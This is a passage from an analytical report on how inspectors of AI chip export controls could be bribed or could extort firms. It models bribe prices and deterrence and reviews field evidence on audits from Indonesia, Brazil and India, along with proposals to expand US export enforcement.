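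Many people would refuse a bribe of any size, and the others would weigh the money against the chance of prison and a lost career. But a good salary cannot match the profit on a large order. Doubling the American officer's pay would cost $150,000 a year, about half the profit on a single smuggled server.

### The forms a bribe can take

Cash is the simplest bribe, and the recipient can spend it anywhere. But an inspector on a modest salary who takes a large amount has to explain purchases such as a new house. Neither side can enforce the deal in court, so an inspector who files the false report first may never get the money, and a smuggler who pays first may get an honest report. They can reduce this risk by agreeing to instalments or by dealing only with people they already know.

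A share of the profits partly solves this problem, because the inspector earns more if the scheme succeeds and has a reason to keep quiet until the last delivery. The Keelung case is close to this. Prosecutors allege that Wang learned Lin's order was going to China and took a share of the proceeds instead of reporting it. The alleged payment was closer to hush money than to a bribe for an inspection report, since UDN does not list Wang among those at the site visit. One per cent of the profit on the whole order would have been about $370,000.

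Conspirators can disguise such payments as ordinary business. In the related case, Ho allegedly issued four invoices to Albatron for installing and configuring servers, work his company never did. About NT$39 million ($1.2 million) left Albatron this way. Prosecutors treat this as looting the distributor, with Lin and Lu as Ho's partners, but a company could use the same kind of invoice to pay an inspector through a friend's business. To catch this, an auditor would have to check that someone did the work, not just that every payment has an invoice.

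Hospitality is cheaper and easier to deny. A dinner may be innocent, though a weekend at a resort after the inspection is harder to justify. The agency can remove much of the doubt by paying for the inspectors' whole trip.

A company can bribe an inspector by promising a job, which leaves no payment to trace at the time of the report. If the job pays $100,000 a year more than the inspector's present post and lasts five years, it is worth up to $500,000, and the money arrives later as ordinary salary. The inspector has to trust the company to keep its promise, but a company that regularly hires former inspectors has a reason to do so, since breaking it could lead other inspectors to distrust its offers.

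State officers can be bribed too. A Taiwanese master's thesis, *海關集體貪瀆犯罪案件特性及其影響因素分析* (2017), studied convictions for customs clearance corruption involving two or more people, after scandals at the ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung. It found that the corruption was well hidden, drew in more accomplices over time, and became routine. These cases show that using several officers does not prevent corruption if they share the bribe. Because the thesis covers only proven cases, it cannot show how common such corruption is.

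### Why a salesperson may not need a bribe

Lin and Wang earned bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 for completing the order, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Super Micro paid the bonuses through its own scheme for sales staff, so the smugglers did not have to. The total, about $147,000, was 0.7% of the smugglers' profit. Reports of the indictment do not mention any payment to Chang.

A salesperson who inspects a customer loses a commission if an honest report stops the sale. A smuggler therefore gets much of the benefit of a bribe without making an offer that the salesperson might refuse or report. Investigators also have less to find, because the commission appears on a payslip and looks exactly like one for a lawful sale. If the salesperson receives only the normal commission and nothing from outside the company, the problem is closer to capture than to bribery.

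A salesperson who hopes to close a sale may easily believe that the customer will rent more space next month. An outsider reading the report can't tell whether the salesperson was lying or just too hopeful.

The arrangement seems to be common. GZERO Media, drawing on the New York Times, says that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team. Salespeople at other companies have had even more freedom. The Taiwan High Court's *臺灣高等法院刑事判決 112年度上訴字第702號*, a judgment in an export-control case, describes a sales manager at GigaIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte, who in 2018 could approve and ship orders of up to 100 units on her own.

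Nvidia's salespeople have a weaker incentive than the company to make sure that customers follow the law. A salesperson receives the bonus within months, while the company would suffer most of the damage from a scandal, which may never happen. The company also has far more to lose from a scandal than it earns from 130 servers. Nvidia says its employees have "every incentive" to make sure that customers comply, which is partly true, because an employee caught helping smugglers can lose a career and go to prison.

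Sales staff are useful for inspections because they know the customer and can arrange a visit quickly, but they could still do that if someone else wrote the report. The company could also withhold the bonus until someone outside the sales team has seen the servers running at the declared site. If that person was honest, this would have exposed the Keelung scheme at the first large delivery.

### Extortion and the compliant firm

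Unlike extortion, bribery needs a willing buyer. The Keelung case falls in between. According to UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*, Wang used what he had discovered to demand that Lin let him sell some of the servers. This was blackmail, but Wang was threatening to reveal something true, so the threat would not have worked on a colleague whose orders were lawful. An extortionist's threat to file a false report works on anyone who can't easily disprove it.

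This harms compliant firms directly and weakens the reason to comply. Suppose complying costs an operator $2 million, while an honest inspector would report a violation, leading to a $5 million fine. The bribe and extortion payment below are made-up figures. In practice, the bribe would depend on the fine and the risk of exposure, among other things.

| Inspector | Cost of complying | Cost of violating | Cheaper choice |
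|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $2 million | $5 million fine | Comply |
| Takes a $2.5 million bribe from violators | $2 million | $2.5 million | Comply, narrowly |
| Also extorts $1 million from compliant firms | $3 million | $2.5 million | Violate |

Let c be the cost of complying, b the bribe that a violator pays and e the payment extorted from a compliant firm. Complying is cheaper only if c + e < b, or c < b − e. The incentive to comply depends on how much more violators pay the inspector than compliant firms do, and extortion shrinks that difference. If an inspector demands the same amount from everyone, the difference is zero and complying only adds to a firm's costs.

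An inspector's threat to file a false report is expensive for an operator because AI hardware loses value quickly. A thousand servers at $400,000 each cost $400 million. If they become obsolete over four years, they lose about $270,000 in value a day. A false report that kept them switched off for ten days would cost about $2.7 million, even if the operator was sure to win an appeal. A large cloud company might be able to wait, but a small one with a loan to repay may have to give in.

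Extortion is harder to keep secret than bribery, because the victim wants to complain while both sides of a bribe want to hide it. Whether an operator does complain depends on what it can prove and on who will carry out the next inspection. If it keeps its own video of the visit, signed chip inventories and electricity records, it has a better chance of disproving a false report. It also needs someone to complain to who does not answer to the inspector's boss and who will keep these records confidential, since they may reveal trade secrets.

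## Does tougher enforcement raise the price of a bribe?

A government worried about corrupt inspectors can raise the fine for breaking the rules, raise the penalties for bribery, pay its inspectors more, or put more effort into uncovering corrupt deals. These measures all toughen enforcement, but they affect the price of a bribe differently. A higher fine for breaking the rules raises the price, because the firm avoids a larger penalty by paying the bribe. Putting more effort into uncovering deals usually lowers it, because a clean report is worth less to the firm if it may later be overturned.

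### A model of a single bribe

Suppose an inspector at a data centre finds a violation. Reporting it honestly would cost the firm an amount F, which includes any fine and other losses, such as seized chips or a cancelled sale. A smuggler therefore has a reason to pay a bribe even where the law sets no fine.

The inspector can instead take a bribe b and file a clean report. Someone later uncovers the deal with probability q, the exposure probability. The firm then pays F plus a penalty T for bribery. The inspector loses R, the value of the job above that of the next best one, and pays a penalty S, which includes a money value for any time in prison.

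- **Bribe floor.** The inspector expects to lose q(R + S) by taking the bribe, and so will not accept less than that.
- **Bribe ceiling.** Without a deal the firm pays F. With a deal it pays b and expects to pay a further q(F + T). The most it will offer is therefore F − q(F + T), or (1 − q)F − qT.
- **Room for a deal.** A deal is possible only if the floor is below the ceiling. Rearranging q(R + S) < (1 − q)F − qT gives q < F ÷ (F + T + R + S). The right-hand side is the critical exposure probability, above which no bribe suits both sides.

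The price will fall somewhere between the floor and the ceiling, depending on who bargains better. The simplest choice is the midpoint.

This model makes several simplifying assumptions. Both sides know all the numbers and judge a gamble by its average result. The inspector has no scruples, can hide the evidence, and keeps the bribe even if the deal is discovered. The people who uncover corrupt deals take no bribes themselves, and a large bribe is no easier to detect than a small one.

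In an example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, F = 100, T = 50, R + S = 5 and q = 0.1.

- Floor: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5
- Ceiling: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85
- Price: (0.5 + 85) ÷ 2 = 42.75
- Critical q: 100 ÷ 155 ≈ 0.645

The table changes one figure at a time. Its last column gives the total a firm can expect to pay once an inspector has caught it, which is the bribe plus q(F + T).

| Change | Floor | Ceiling | Price | Critical q | Caught firm's expected cost |
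|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 85 | 42.75 | 0.645 | 57.75 |
| F doubled to 200 | 0.5 | 175 | 87.75 | 0.784 | 112.75 |
| T doubled to 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 40.25 | 0.488 | 60.25 |
| R + S doubled to 10 | 1 | 85 | 43 | 0.625 | 58 |
| q raised to 0.3 | 1.5 | 55 | 28.25 | 0.645 | 73.25 |

Doubling F roughly doubles the price. It also raises the critical q, so deals become possible where the risk of exposure used to rule them out, because bribery saves more while the penalties for it stay the same. If the law also doubled T, R and S, the price would still double, but the critical q would stay at 0.645. A legislature that raises fines for compute violations should therefore raise the penalties for bribery at the same time.

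Raising q to 0.3 cuts the price by a third, because exposure would cost the firm 150 and the inspector only 5. Each extra percentage point of q lowers the ceiling by 1.5 and raises the floor by 0.05, so the gap between them shrinks from 84.5 to 53.5. If exposure would cost the inspector more than the firm, a higher q would raise the price instead.

### Dearer bribes deter, but less than honest fines

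A firm deciding whether to break a rule cares about its total expected cost if caught. With the midpoint price, that cost is (F + q(F + T + R + S)) ÷ 2. Each extra dollar of F adds (1 + q) ÷ 2 dollars, or 55 cents when q is 0.1. Doubling F therefore still deters, because it raises the caught firm's expected cost from 57.75 to 112.75 dollars. With an honest inspector, the cost would have risen from 100 to 200 dollars.

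Fewer violations also mean fewer opportunities for bribery. Imagine 100 firms whose gains from cheating are spread evenly between $0 and $100 million, and an inspector who finds half of all violations. A firm cheats if its gain is more than half the cost of being caught.

| | Firms that cheat | Bribes | Total paid in bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 100, q = 0.1 | 71 | 36 | $1.5 billion |
| F = 200, q = 0.1 | 44 | 22 | $1.9 billion |
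| F = 100, q = 0.3 | 63 | 32 | $0.9 billion |

In this example the higher fine makes bribes both dearer and rarer, although inspectors as a group collect more money.

The result could go the other way if inspectors differ. Suppose one inspector's deals come to light 70% of the time, perhaps because of a talkative colleague. When F is 100, no bribe is worth paying, because 0.7 is above the critical value of 0.645. When F is 200, the critical value rises to 0.784 and a deal becomes possible. Another inspector might have a conscience and want $100 million on top of the ordinary floor to sign a false report. A firm facing a loss of $100 million will not offer that much, but a firm facing a loss of $200 million might. A higher fine therefore reduces the number of bribes only if it leads more firms to comply than it leads inspectors to sell. One reason to look at field evidence is that algebra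 cannot determine which effect is larger.

The price of a bribe is a poor measure of corruption. It rises when fines go up, whether bribes become rarer or more common. It falls both when investigators get better at uncovering deals and when inspectors have less to lose. An investigator who hears that bribes have become expensive still needs to know how many firms break the rules and how many of those pay bribes.

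### Paying inspectors to stay honest

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered two ways to keep enforcers honest. One was to pay them more and monitor them, so that they have a good job to lose. The other was to make them "partners" of the victims in claiming compensation, so that they profit from catching offenders.

In the model above, higher pay raises R, which works well against small bribes. If a driver offers a police officer $50 and one deal in ten is discovered, the job has to be worth only $500 more than the officer's next best option. In the data-centre example, the firm would pay up to $85 million, so R + S would have to reach $850 million, far beyond any inspector's pay.

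Good pay is more useful when the probability of exposure is high. If q were 0.6, the ceiling would fall to 10, and an inspector with about $17 million to lose would refuse. That is still a lot for a salary to provide, though the prospect of a long prison sentence might account for much of the loss.

Under Becker and Stigler's scheme, an officer in the last year before retirement has little future salary to lose, so dismissal is a weak threat just when the officer knows the industry best. A pension that a corrupt officer forfeits restores the threat. Becker and Stigler also considered requiring each enforcer to post a bond, a deposit the enforcer loses if caught. A bond costs the government less than a high salary, but few inspectors could afford one large enough to deter bribery here.

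These schemes rely on somebody honest to catch the corrupt inspector. In *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992) pointed out that earlier models had overlooked a recursive problem. An officer bargaining over a bribe knows that a second officer may catch them and may also take a bribe. When they accounted for this, they found that the conditions for controlling corruption differ from the conventional wisdom.

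A simple extension of the data-centre example, cruder than their model, shows how much this can matter. If the deal comes to light, the firm and the inspector together lose F + T + R + S, or 155. Suppose that the second officer runs no risk and agrees to keep quiet for half of that, 77.5. The original deal saves the firm 100, so it is worth doing as long as q × 77.5 is less than 100, which is true even if exposure is certain. Hiring more people to watch the inspectors would then not stop the deal, and would only spread the money among more people. Raising T would still help. If T were 150, the second officer would charge 127.5, and deals would stop once q passed 0.784.

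### Rewards for reporting violations

A reward makes an inspector think twice before burying a violation, because a false report then means giving up money. The most complete treatment is by Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*. They assume that the authorities undo the bribe when they discover it, so their bribes differ in size from those above. The condition for a deal is the same, however. In the notation used here, with a reward r for reporting a violation, the two sides can agree only if

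q(F + T + R + S) < F − r.

With the original figures, the left side is 15.5, so a reward of $84.5 million would end bribery. The government could pay it out of the $100 million fine and keep the rest.

The trouble is that an inspector who earns $84.5 million for every reported violation has an excellent reason to invent some. Polinsky and Shavell call this framing: reporting an innocent person for the reward. It also makes an extortionist's threat credible. If a framed person proves their innocence with probability q_F, and the inspector then loses the reward and pays a penalty S_F, the inspector will frame someone only if

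(1 − q_F) × r > q_F × S_F.

A reward low enough to prevent framing may be far too low to prevent bribery. In one worked example, offenders and enforcers each have $10,000 to lose, an offence does $1,500 of harm, and people's gains from committing it are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. The best reward is $638. This removes the motive for framing, but stopping bribery would take a reward of $8,000, so caught offenders still pay bribes of $7,546.

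Fighting corruption is still worthwhile even if some of it remains. If enforcers were honest, people who stood to gain less than $1,100 from breaking the law would obey it, and 45% of the population would offend. With bribery and extortion left unchecked, the threshold falls to $539 and 73% offend. Penalties for corruption and the small reward raise the threshold back to $935 and reduce the share who offend to 53%.

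The best policy depends heavily on the circumstances. When Polinsky and Shavell assume that enforcers bargain less well and have fewer chances to frame people, the best reward rises to $9,600. Bribery then stops, but innocent people who are open to framing pay $9,386 each in extortion. For compute inspections, the choice of reward should depend on how easily an honest operator can disprove a false charge. An operator accused of losing 200 chips can bring in a second inspector to count them. A charge that a safety test was careless is much harder to disprove, so a large reward would be more dangerous in an audit of a developer's conduct.

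Mishra (2004), in *Corruption*, a survey of the economic literature, sees a basic conflict between preventing collusion and preventing extortion. He describes another approach, from Jean Tirole's work in the 1980s: making the inspector's report less valuable. An inspector has less to sell if lying can change little, or if less money depends on the lie. Mishra's example is tax offices, where computers that cross-check records leave a corrupt inspector with less information to distort. This reasoning counts against letting a $100 million penalty depend on one person's visit.

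Bribes also give inspectors a reason to look for violations. An inspector who expects $42.75 million for finding a violation will search every rack, while an honest colleague on a fixed salary gains nothing from the extra work. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png addressed this problem in *Corruptible law enforcers: how should they be compensated?* (1995) by using rewards to encourage enforcers to put in the right amount of effort, and they concluded that a society should eliminate bribery altogether.

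### Whether higher fines can make up for bribery

Mookherjee and Png reached that conclusion by assuming that fines have no upper limit. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that nobody can pay more than they own, and concluded that it is sometimes best to tolerate some bribery.

Whether higher fines can compensate for corruption depends on the same assumption. If offenders pay a bribe equal to half the fine, doubling a $100 fine to $200 leads to a $100 bribe, which deters as much as a $100 fine would without corruption. But Polinsky and Shavell argue that, in their model, the fine should already be as high as the offender can afford, which leaves no room to raise it. Even without corruption, a high fine lets the state spend less on catching people. They accept that real fines are often lower, for instance because people dislike risk, and that raising them can then offset at least part of the damage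 from corruption.

Large AI companies and cloud providers can pay higher fines, but a front company can't. If a firm that exists only to buy servers has $5 million in the bank, raising its fine from $100 million to $200 million has no effect, because it can't pay either amount. It can still lose the servers and the profit on them, so seizing the goods probably matters more to a smuggler than the size of the fine.

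Firms that meet honest inspectors also face the doubled fine, as Polinsky and Shavell note. An operator that makes a paperwork mistake and refuses to bribe anyone pays the full $200 million, while a smuggler who meets a corrupt inspector pays a bribe of less than half that. The higher fine also does harm if it leads honest operators to avoid lawful projects that carry some risk of a mistake.

### Punishing only the one who takes the bribe

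Most countries punish both sides of a bribe, which gives both a reason to stay silent. In *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe should be Treated as Legal*, Kaushik Basu proposed changing this for "harassment bribes", which people pay to get something they are already entitled to. The person who paid would face no punishment and would get the money back if a court convicted the official, who would face a heavier penalty than before. Victims would then have good reason to report the bribe afterwards, and officials who expected this would stop asking for bribes.

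In compute inspections, this immunity covers an operator that has obeyed every rule but must pay an inspector to sign off the site, not a smuggler who pays to hide missing servers. Extending it to the smuggler could easily backfire. If the law abolished T but still collected F when a deal came to light, the firm would have less to fear, so the ceiling would rise from 85 to 90 and the critical q from 0.645 to 0.952. The firm would also not report the inspector, because it would get back its $45 million bribe but pay a $100 million fine. Forgiving the fine as well would make it report, but then firms could cheat, pay the inspector, report the inspector and recover the bribe.

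A partial discount might work better. The original penalties would stand, but a firm that reported its own bribe would recover the money and pay a reduced fine of $30 million. After paying a bribe of $42.75 million, the firm expects to lose another $15 million if it stays quiet, but comes out $12.75 million ahead if it reports the inspector. An inspector who foresees this will refuse the bribe, and the firm will pay the full $100 million. Competition authorities similarly offer leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess.

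Even the narrow version faces serious objections. The first practical difficulty is that the two sorts of bribe are hard to tell apart. An operator caught hiding servers will say it was a victim of harassment, and the inspector will say the operator was guilty and offered the money. A court will struggle to choose between them unless someone can establish whether the site was in order on the day of the visit.

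Many victims would also stay silent because they fear the next inspection. Getting back a $1 million payment is little help if that inspection leaves a hall full of servers idle. Immunity is worth more if the operator can ask for different inspectors afterwards.

Immunity might also make payment more common. Some firms refuse to pay because it is a crime, and their lawyers can tell an inspector so. Making payment legal would remove that excuse, and perhaps some of the shame. An immune payer could also keep a recording and threaten to report the inspector unless future inspections go well. Polinsky and Shavell mention a similar threat as an obstacle to bribery, because an enforcer who fears it may refuse the money. But once the enforcer has accepted, the payer can use the threat to influence every later report.

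Polinsky and Shavell's view of extortion seems to contradict Basu's. They conclude that the state should not punish extortion, because an inspector who can no longer extort money will frame the victim for the reward instead, which is worse. This argument doesn't apply to salaried inspectors who receive no reward, since they gain nothing from framing anyone. Polinsky and Shavell also note that their result might fail if inspectors have to work to create opportunities for framing, since punishing extortion would discourage that work, or if some inspectors are only bluffing when they threaten to frame someone. Basu's harassment bribes don't require framing either, since an official can just withhold a permit. For compute inspections by salaried officers, the case for punishing extortion looks much stronger than Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests.

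### Models of AI auditors and regulators

Researchers have begun to apply game theory to the oversight of AI companies. The most relevant work for inspections is *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), which examines how the government should pay private regulators in a "regulatory market". In such a market, the government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet the targets.

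In the model, a regulator first chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff, which costs it one unit of profit. In the main example, a high-quality regulator detects unsafe development 60% of the time, and a low-quality one never does. The companies, which are racing one another for a large prize, see the regulator's choice before deciding how to behave. Skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% risk of disaster, and a company that gets caught has to slow down.

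Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying regulators, each worth 1.2 units per company. A "bounty" pays only when the regulator catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. In the important case, where a company behaves safely only when it faces a high-quality regulator, the regulator's profits are as follows.

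| | High-quality regulator | Low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty pays regulators for catching unsafe companies. A high-quality regulator loses money under this scheme because it deters unsafe behaviour and so catches nobody, while a low-quality one at least breaks even. Under the vigilant payment, a regulator loses its fee if it misses unsafe behaviour. The high-quality regulator earns the fee because there is nothing to miss, but the low-quality one loses it by missing the unsafe behaviour that its own low quality encourages.

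A simulation followed 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their most successful peers over time. With bounties, regulators stopped investing in quality, and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With vigilant payments, many regulators chose high quality and unsafe behaviour fell. It did not disappear, because regulators sometimes grew complacent after a long run of good behaviour. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a related study of enforcement in general, argues that monitors who are paid for each detection expect strong deterrence to cut their income, so an authority may not be able to get them to monitor intensively.

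Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a single government regulator that always invests in quality. The government regulator reduced risk more, but it slowed companies down in cases where speed is worth the risk in the model. They find that this overregulation stops being an important worry once the harm an AI disaster would do to outsiders is large enough.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the parts of regulator, developer and user. A strict regulator bears the cost of monitoring and receives a reward for each unsafe developer it catches. Under the paper's payoffs, if users trust AI regardless, a regulator gains from being strict only when the developer is unsafe and the reward exceeds the combined cost of monitoring and punishing. That threshold is 1 unit when the monitoring cost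 is low and 5.5 when it is high. Both language models played more pessimistically than the standard theory predicts, but their results differed. When users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o's players moved towards trust and safe development, while Mistral's users mostly stayed distrustful. These results come from two language models of 2024, so they are rather weak evidence of how a human inspector would behave.

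*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added journalists and other commentators, who can investigate either the developers or the regulators. A commentator who investigates incurs a cost c and always gives correct advice. One who guesses is wrong with probability w and, when wrong, misses out on a reputational benefit B and suffers a loss L. If users are listening, investigating is worthwhile when w(B + L) > c. The paper concludes that the media can act as a "soft" form of regulation if somebody covers the cost of good reporting. In a bribery case, a newspaper that investigates regulators raises q, although its reporters could also take bribes.

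None of these models includes a bribe. A bad regulator in them saves the cost of monitoring but receives nothing from the developer for doing so. Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, observes that evolutionary models of AI governance have mostly studied the incentives of regulators and auditors. He instead holds the audit mechanism fixed and studies which of two AI systems people adopt. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model capture or collusion, and that a company's rewards to its regulator could outweigh anything the government offers. They suggest that a company would find it harder to win over many private regulators than one public regulator. That seems doubtful if the company needs only one regulator's approval and can choose which one.

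The case for vigilant payments also depends on the government discovering what the regulator missed, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only one missed violation in ten, a low-quality regulator would keep its fee 90% of the time, and the fee would have to exceed 10 units, rather than 1, to make high quality more profitable for the regulator.

A vigilant payment works better than a bounty against laziness, but it protects less against bribery. Suppose the fee is $10 million, q is 0.1 and the other figures match the data-centre example. A regulator on a bounty gives up the whole fee by hiding a violation, so its bribe floor is $10.5 million. A regulator on a vigilant payment loses the fee only if the government finds out, so its floor is $1.5 million. Neither payment would stop the deal, because both floors are well below the $85 million ceiling.

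## What field evidence shows about stricter enforcement

Theory doesn't settle whether tougher enforcement does more to make firms comply or to tempt inspectors to sell favorable reports. Nobody has tested this on chip inspections, but economists have tested stricter checks on village roads, town halls and factories. In each case the stricter checks were assigned at random, so the researchers could compare otherwise similar places. Most of the changes made an inspection more likely, which helps only if inspectors find violations they can prove and someone then imposes a penalty.

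### Audits of Indonesian village roads

In 2003, 608 villages on the island of Java were each about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically around $8,800. Villagers elected a team to buy the materials and hire the workers, and a dishonest team could bill for more rock or labour than it used. For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken picked some villages at random and told them, before building began, that the government's audit agency would check their project. The other villages kept the usual audit chance of about 4%.

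Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug ten square holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals any. Olken counted any amount a village reported above these estimates as missing.

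In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. This fall of 8.5 percentage points, or nearly a third, is an imprecise estimate. One statistical adjustment shrinks it to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. When Olken included the culverts and retaining walls beside the roads, the fall was about nine points whichever adjustment he made.

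The chance of an audit rose 25-fold, to 100%, but the chance of exposure and punishment stayed much lower, which may be why the audits did not reduce theft more. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork, such as a badly kept ledger, and they had few if any cases strong enough to prosecute. Olken estimates that theft fell furthest, to about 6% of spending, in villages where the head would face voters within two years and so had more to lose.

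The auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In villages facing an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These differences are large, since only 30% of households had anyone working on the project. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation. Officials could also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but people with many social ties, whom officials could presumably trust too, did not gain jobs in the same way. Officials who could no longer safely steal gravel may have given jobs to their relatives instead.

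In a separate experiment, Olken gave villagers anonymous comment forms about the project. Theft fell when schools handed out the forms, but not when neighbourhood heads did. The forms the heads handed out also came back with more favourable comments, probably because the heads had given them to their supporters. An inspector who lets the host choose which servers to examine risks a similarly biased sample.

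Olken's experiment was too short to show whether the auditors would stay honest. Their scores broadly agreed with those of his engineers, so the auditors weren't simply selling good reports. But Olken warns that villages and auditors who meet year after year may find it easier to arrange bribes.

### Random audits in Brazil

Brazil's audits provide more evidence about penalties. Since 2003, the federal comptroller's office has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities undergoing their first audit with municipalities that had been audited before. The earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely.

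Municipalities with and without an earlier audit faced the same chance of a future one, so the earlier audit must have reduced corruption in some way other than by changing that chance. Avis and colleagues argue that it changed how likely mayors thought an audit was. The number of audit lotteries varied from year to year with the federal budget, so mayors had to guess their risk from what happened to them and their neighbours. In places with local media, one more audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%, even though it didn't change the municipality's own chance of being audited.

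The researchers then fitted a mathematical model of mayors' and voters' choices to the data. According to the model, 72% of the fall in corruption came from fear of legal costs, and much less came from elections. That fear was reasonable, since courts convicted fewer than 50 mayors of misconduct in 2004 but more than 400 in 2009, and a conviction barred a mayor from office for at least five years. In the model, raising legal costs by 10% would reduce corruption by about 9.8%. Raising the audit probability by 10% would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, who cannot stand again.

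These simulations depend on the model, but a separate experiment supports their conclusion. Avis and colleagues report that the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing that showed waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

Brazil's results come from unusually strong inspections. The comptroller's office recruits auditors by competitive examination, pays them well, and sends 10 to 15 of them to a municipality for one or two weeks. A mayor would have to bribe several people with good jobs to lose. Unlike Olken's study, this one measures corruption by the auditors' own count of irregularities, so mayors who had merely learned to hide theft would look more honest. The researchers tested for this and found no support for it.

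### More visits to factories in Gujarat

Extra visits achieved much less in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, run with an environmental regulator, that doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and also assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories complied with pollution limits only slightly more often.

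In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the factories in the experiment were more than twice as likely as the others to be visited, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters. Counting only visits and citations would have made the programme look like a success.

The researchers favour poor targeting as the explanation. When the regulator decided for itself where to inspect, it visited half the factories less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate, again with a model, that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also found that the regulator had poor information about each factory's pollution, so it could have done even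 better.

An official who chooses which sites to visit can use local knowledge, which random inspections give up, but can also take a bribe to stay away. A sensible compromise is to let specialists direct most visits and to assign the rest by a lottery they cannot influence. If the random visits keep finding serious violations, someone should investigate why the specialists had passed over those sites.

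### What happens to the price of a bribe

None of these experiments recorded what a bribe cost. Both sides hide the payment, so it is hard to measure directly, and the best-known direct measurements involve small sums.

For a study published in 2009, Olken and Patrick Barron had surveyors ride with truck drivers on 304 trips to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh. The surveyors saw drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. As the government withdrew troops from the province and the number of checkpoints fell, the average payment at the remaining checkpoints rose.

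A 2016 study by Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Olken is closer to the question of tougher enforcement. It examined property tax in Punjab, Pakistan, when the government paid collectors partly according to the tax they brought in. Revenue grew faster, mainly because a small number of owners began to pay tax on the true value of their property. Most owners paid no more tax than before but reported higher bribes. This fits the bribe model, in which rewarding honest reporting raises the smallest bribe a collector will accept, so some corrupt deals collapse and the rest become more expensive.

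### The American build-up

The US government has expanded enforcement of its chip export controls since 2025 and has proposed going further. In his February testimony to a House subcommittee, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) said that his export enforcement office at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cost $87 million in fiscal year 2025. That year it generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. The total, about $278 million, is more than three times the office's cost.

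That ratio is a poor measure of deterrence, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect no penalties. It can also depend on one or two cases. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports a record pace of civil penalties, with over $258 million in the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026. Almost all of that came from one $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment.

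Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave Congress different totals in July. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that he put penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, presumably counting different periods or cases than Peters did. Both officials' totals are large, but the biggest penalties they cited were against established companies, for equipment, design software and microelectronics. Those penalties provide little evidence about whether smugglers of AI servers are deterred.

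The proposals affect different parts of the problem.

| Measure | Change | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control officers abroad | From 25 to over 65 | More inspections | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
| Criminal investigators | 290 more | More exposure | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
| Time limit for bringing a case | From five years to ten | More exposure | Supported by Peters |
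| Maximum fine | From twice to four times the transaction's value | Higher penalty | Bill introduced in November 2025 |
| Chip licences for five more countries | New requirement | A check before shipment | In force since November 2026 |

Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) gives the bureau's total request as $450 million, up from the $235 million Congress enacted for fiscal year 2026. Export control officers made about 1,600 checks in fiscal year 2025, or about 65 each if the 25 officers now abroad made them all. At that pace, 65 officers would make about 4,200 checks a year. This would be a much smaller increase than in Olken's villages, and if the officers only read labels, the extra visits could achieve as little as those in Gujarat.

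Some of the less conspicuous requests may matter more, such as those Mondaq lists for 57 analysts and 38 engineers. The analysts could help choose better targets, and the engineers would serve as expert witnesses in criminal trials. The Indonesian auditors lacked evidence that would stand up in court, and an engineer who can show that a server is a replica would help supply it.

A longer time limit also raises the chance of exposure without more visits. Suppose investigators have a 5% chance each year of uncovering an old violation. Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, and over ten years it is about 40%. The extra time would help most in cases that depend on payment records or a former employee's testimony, but it would not recover the chips.

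### Fines and the smuggler's profit

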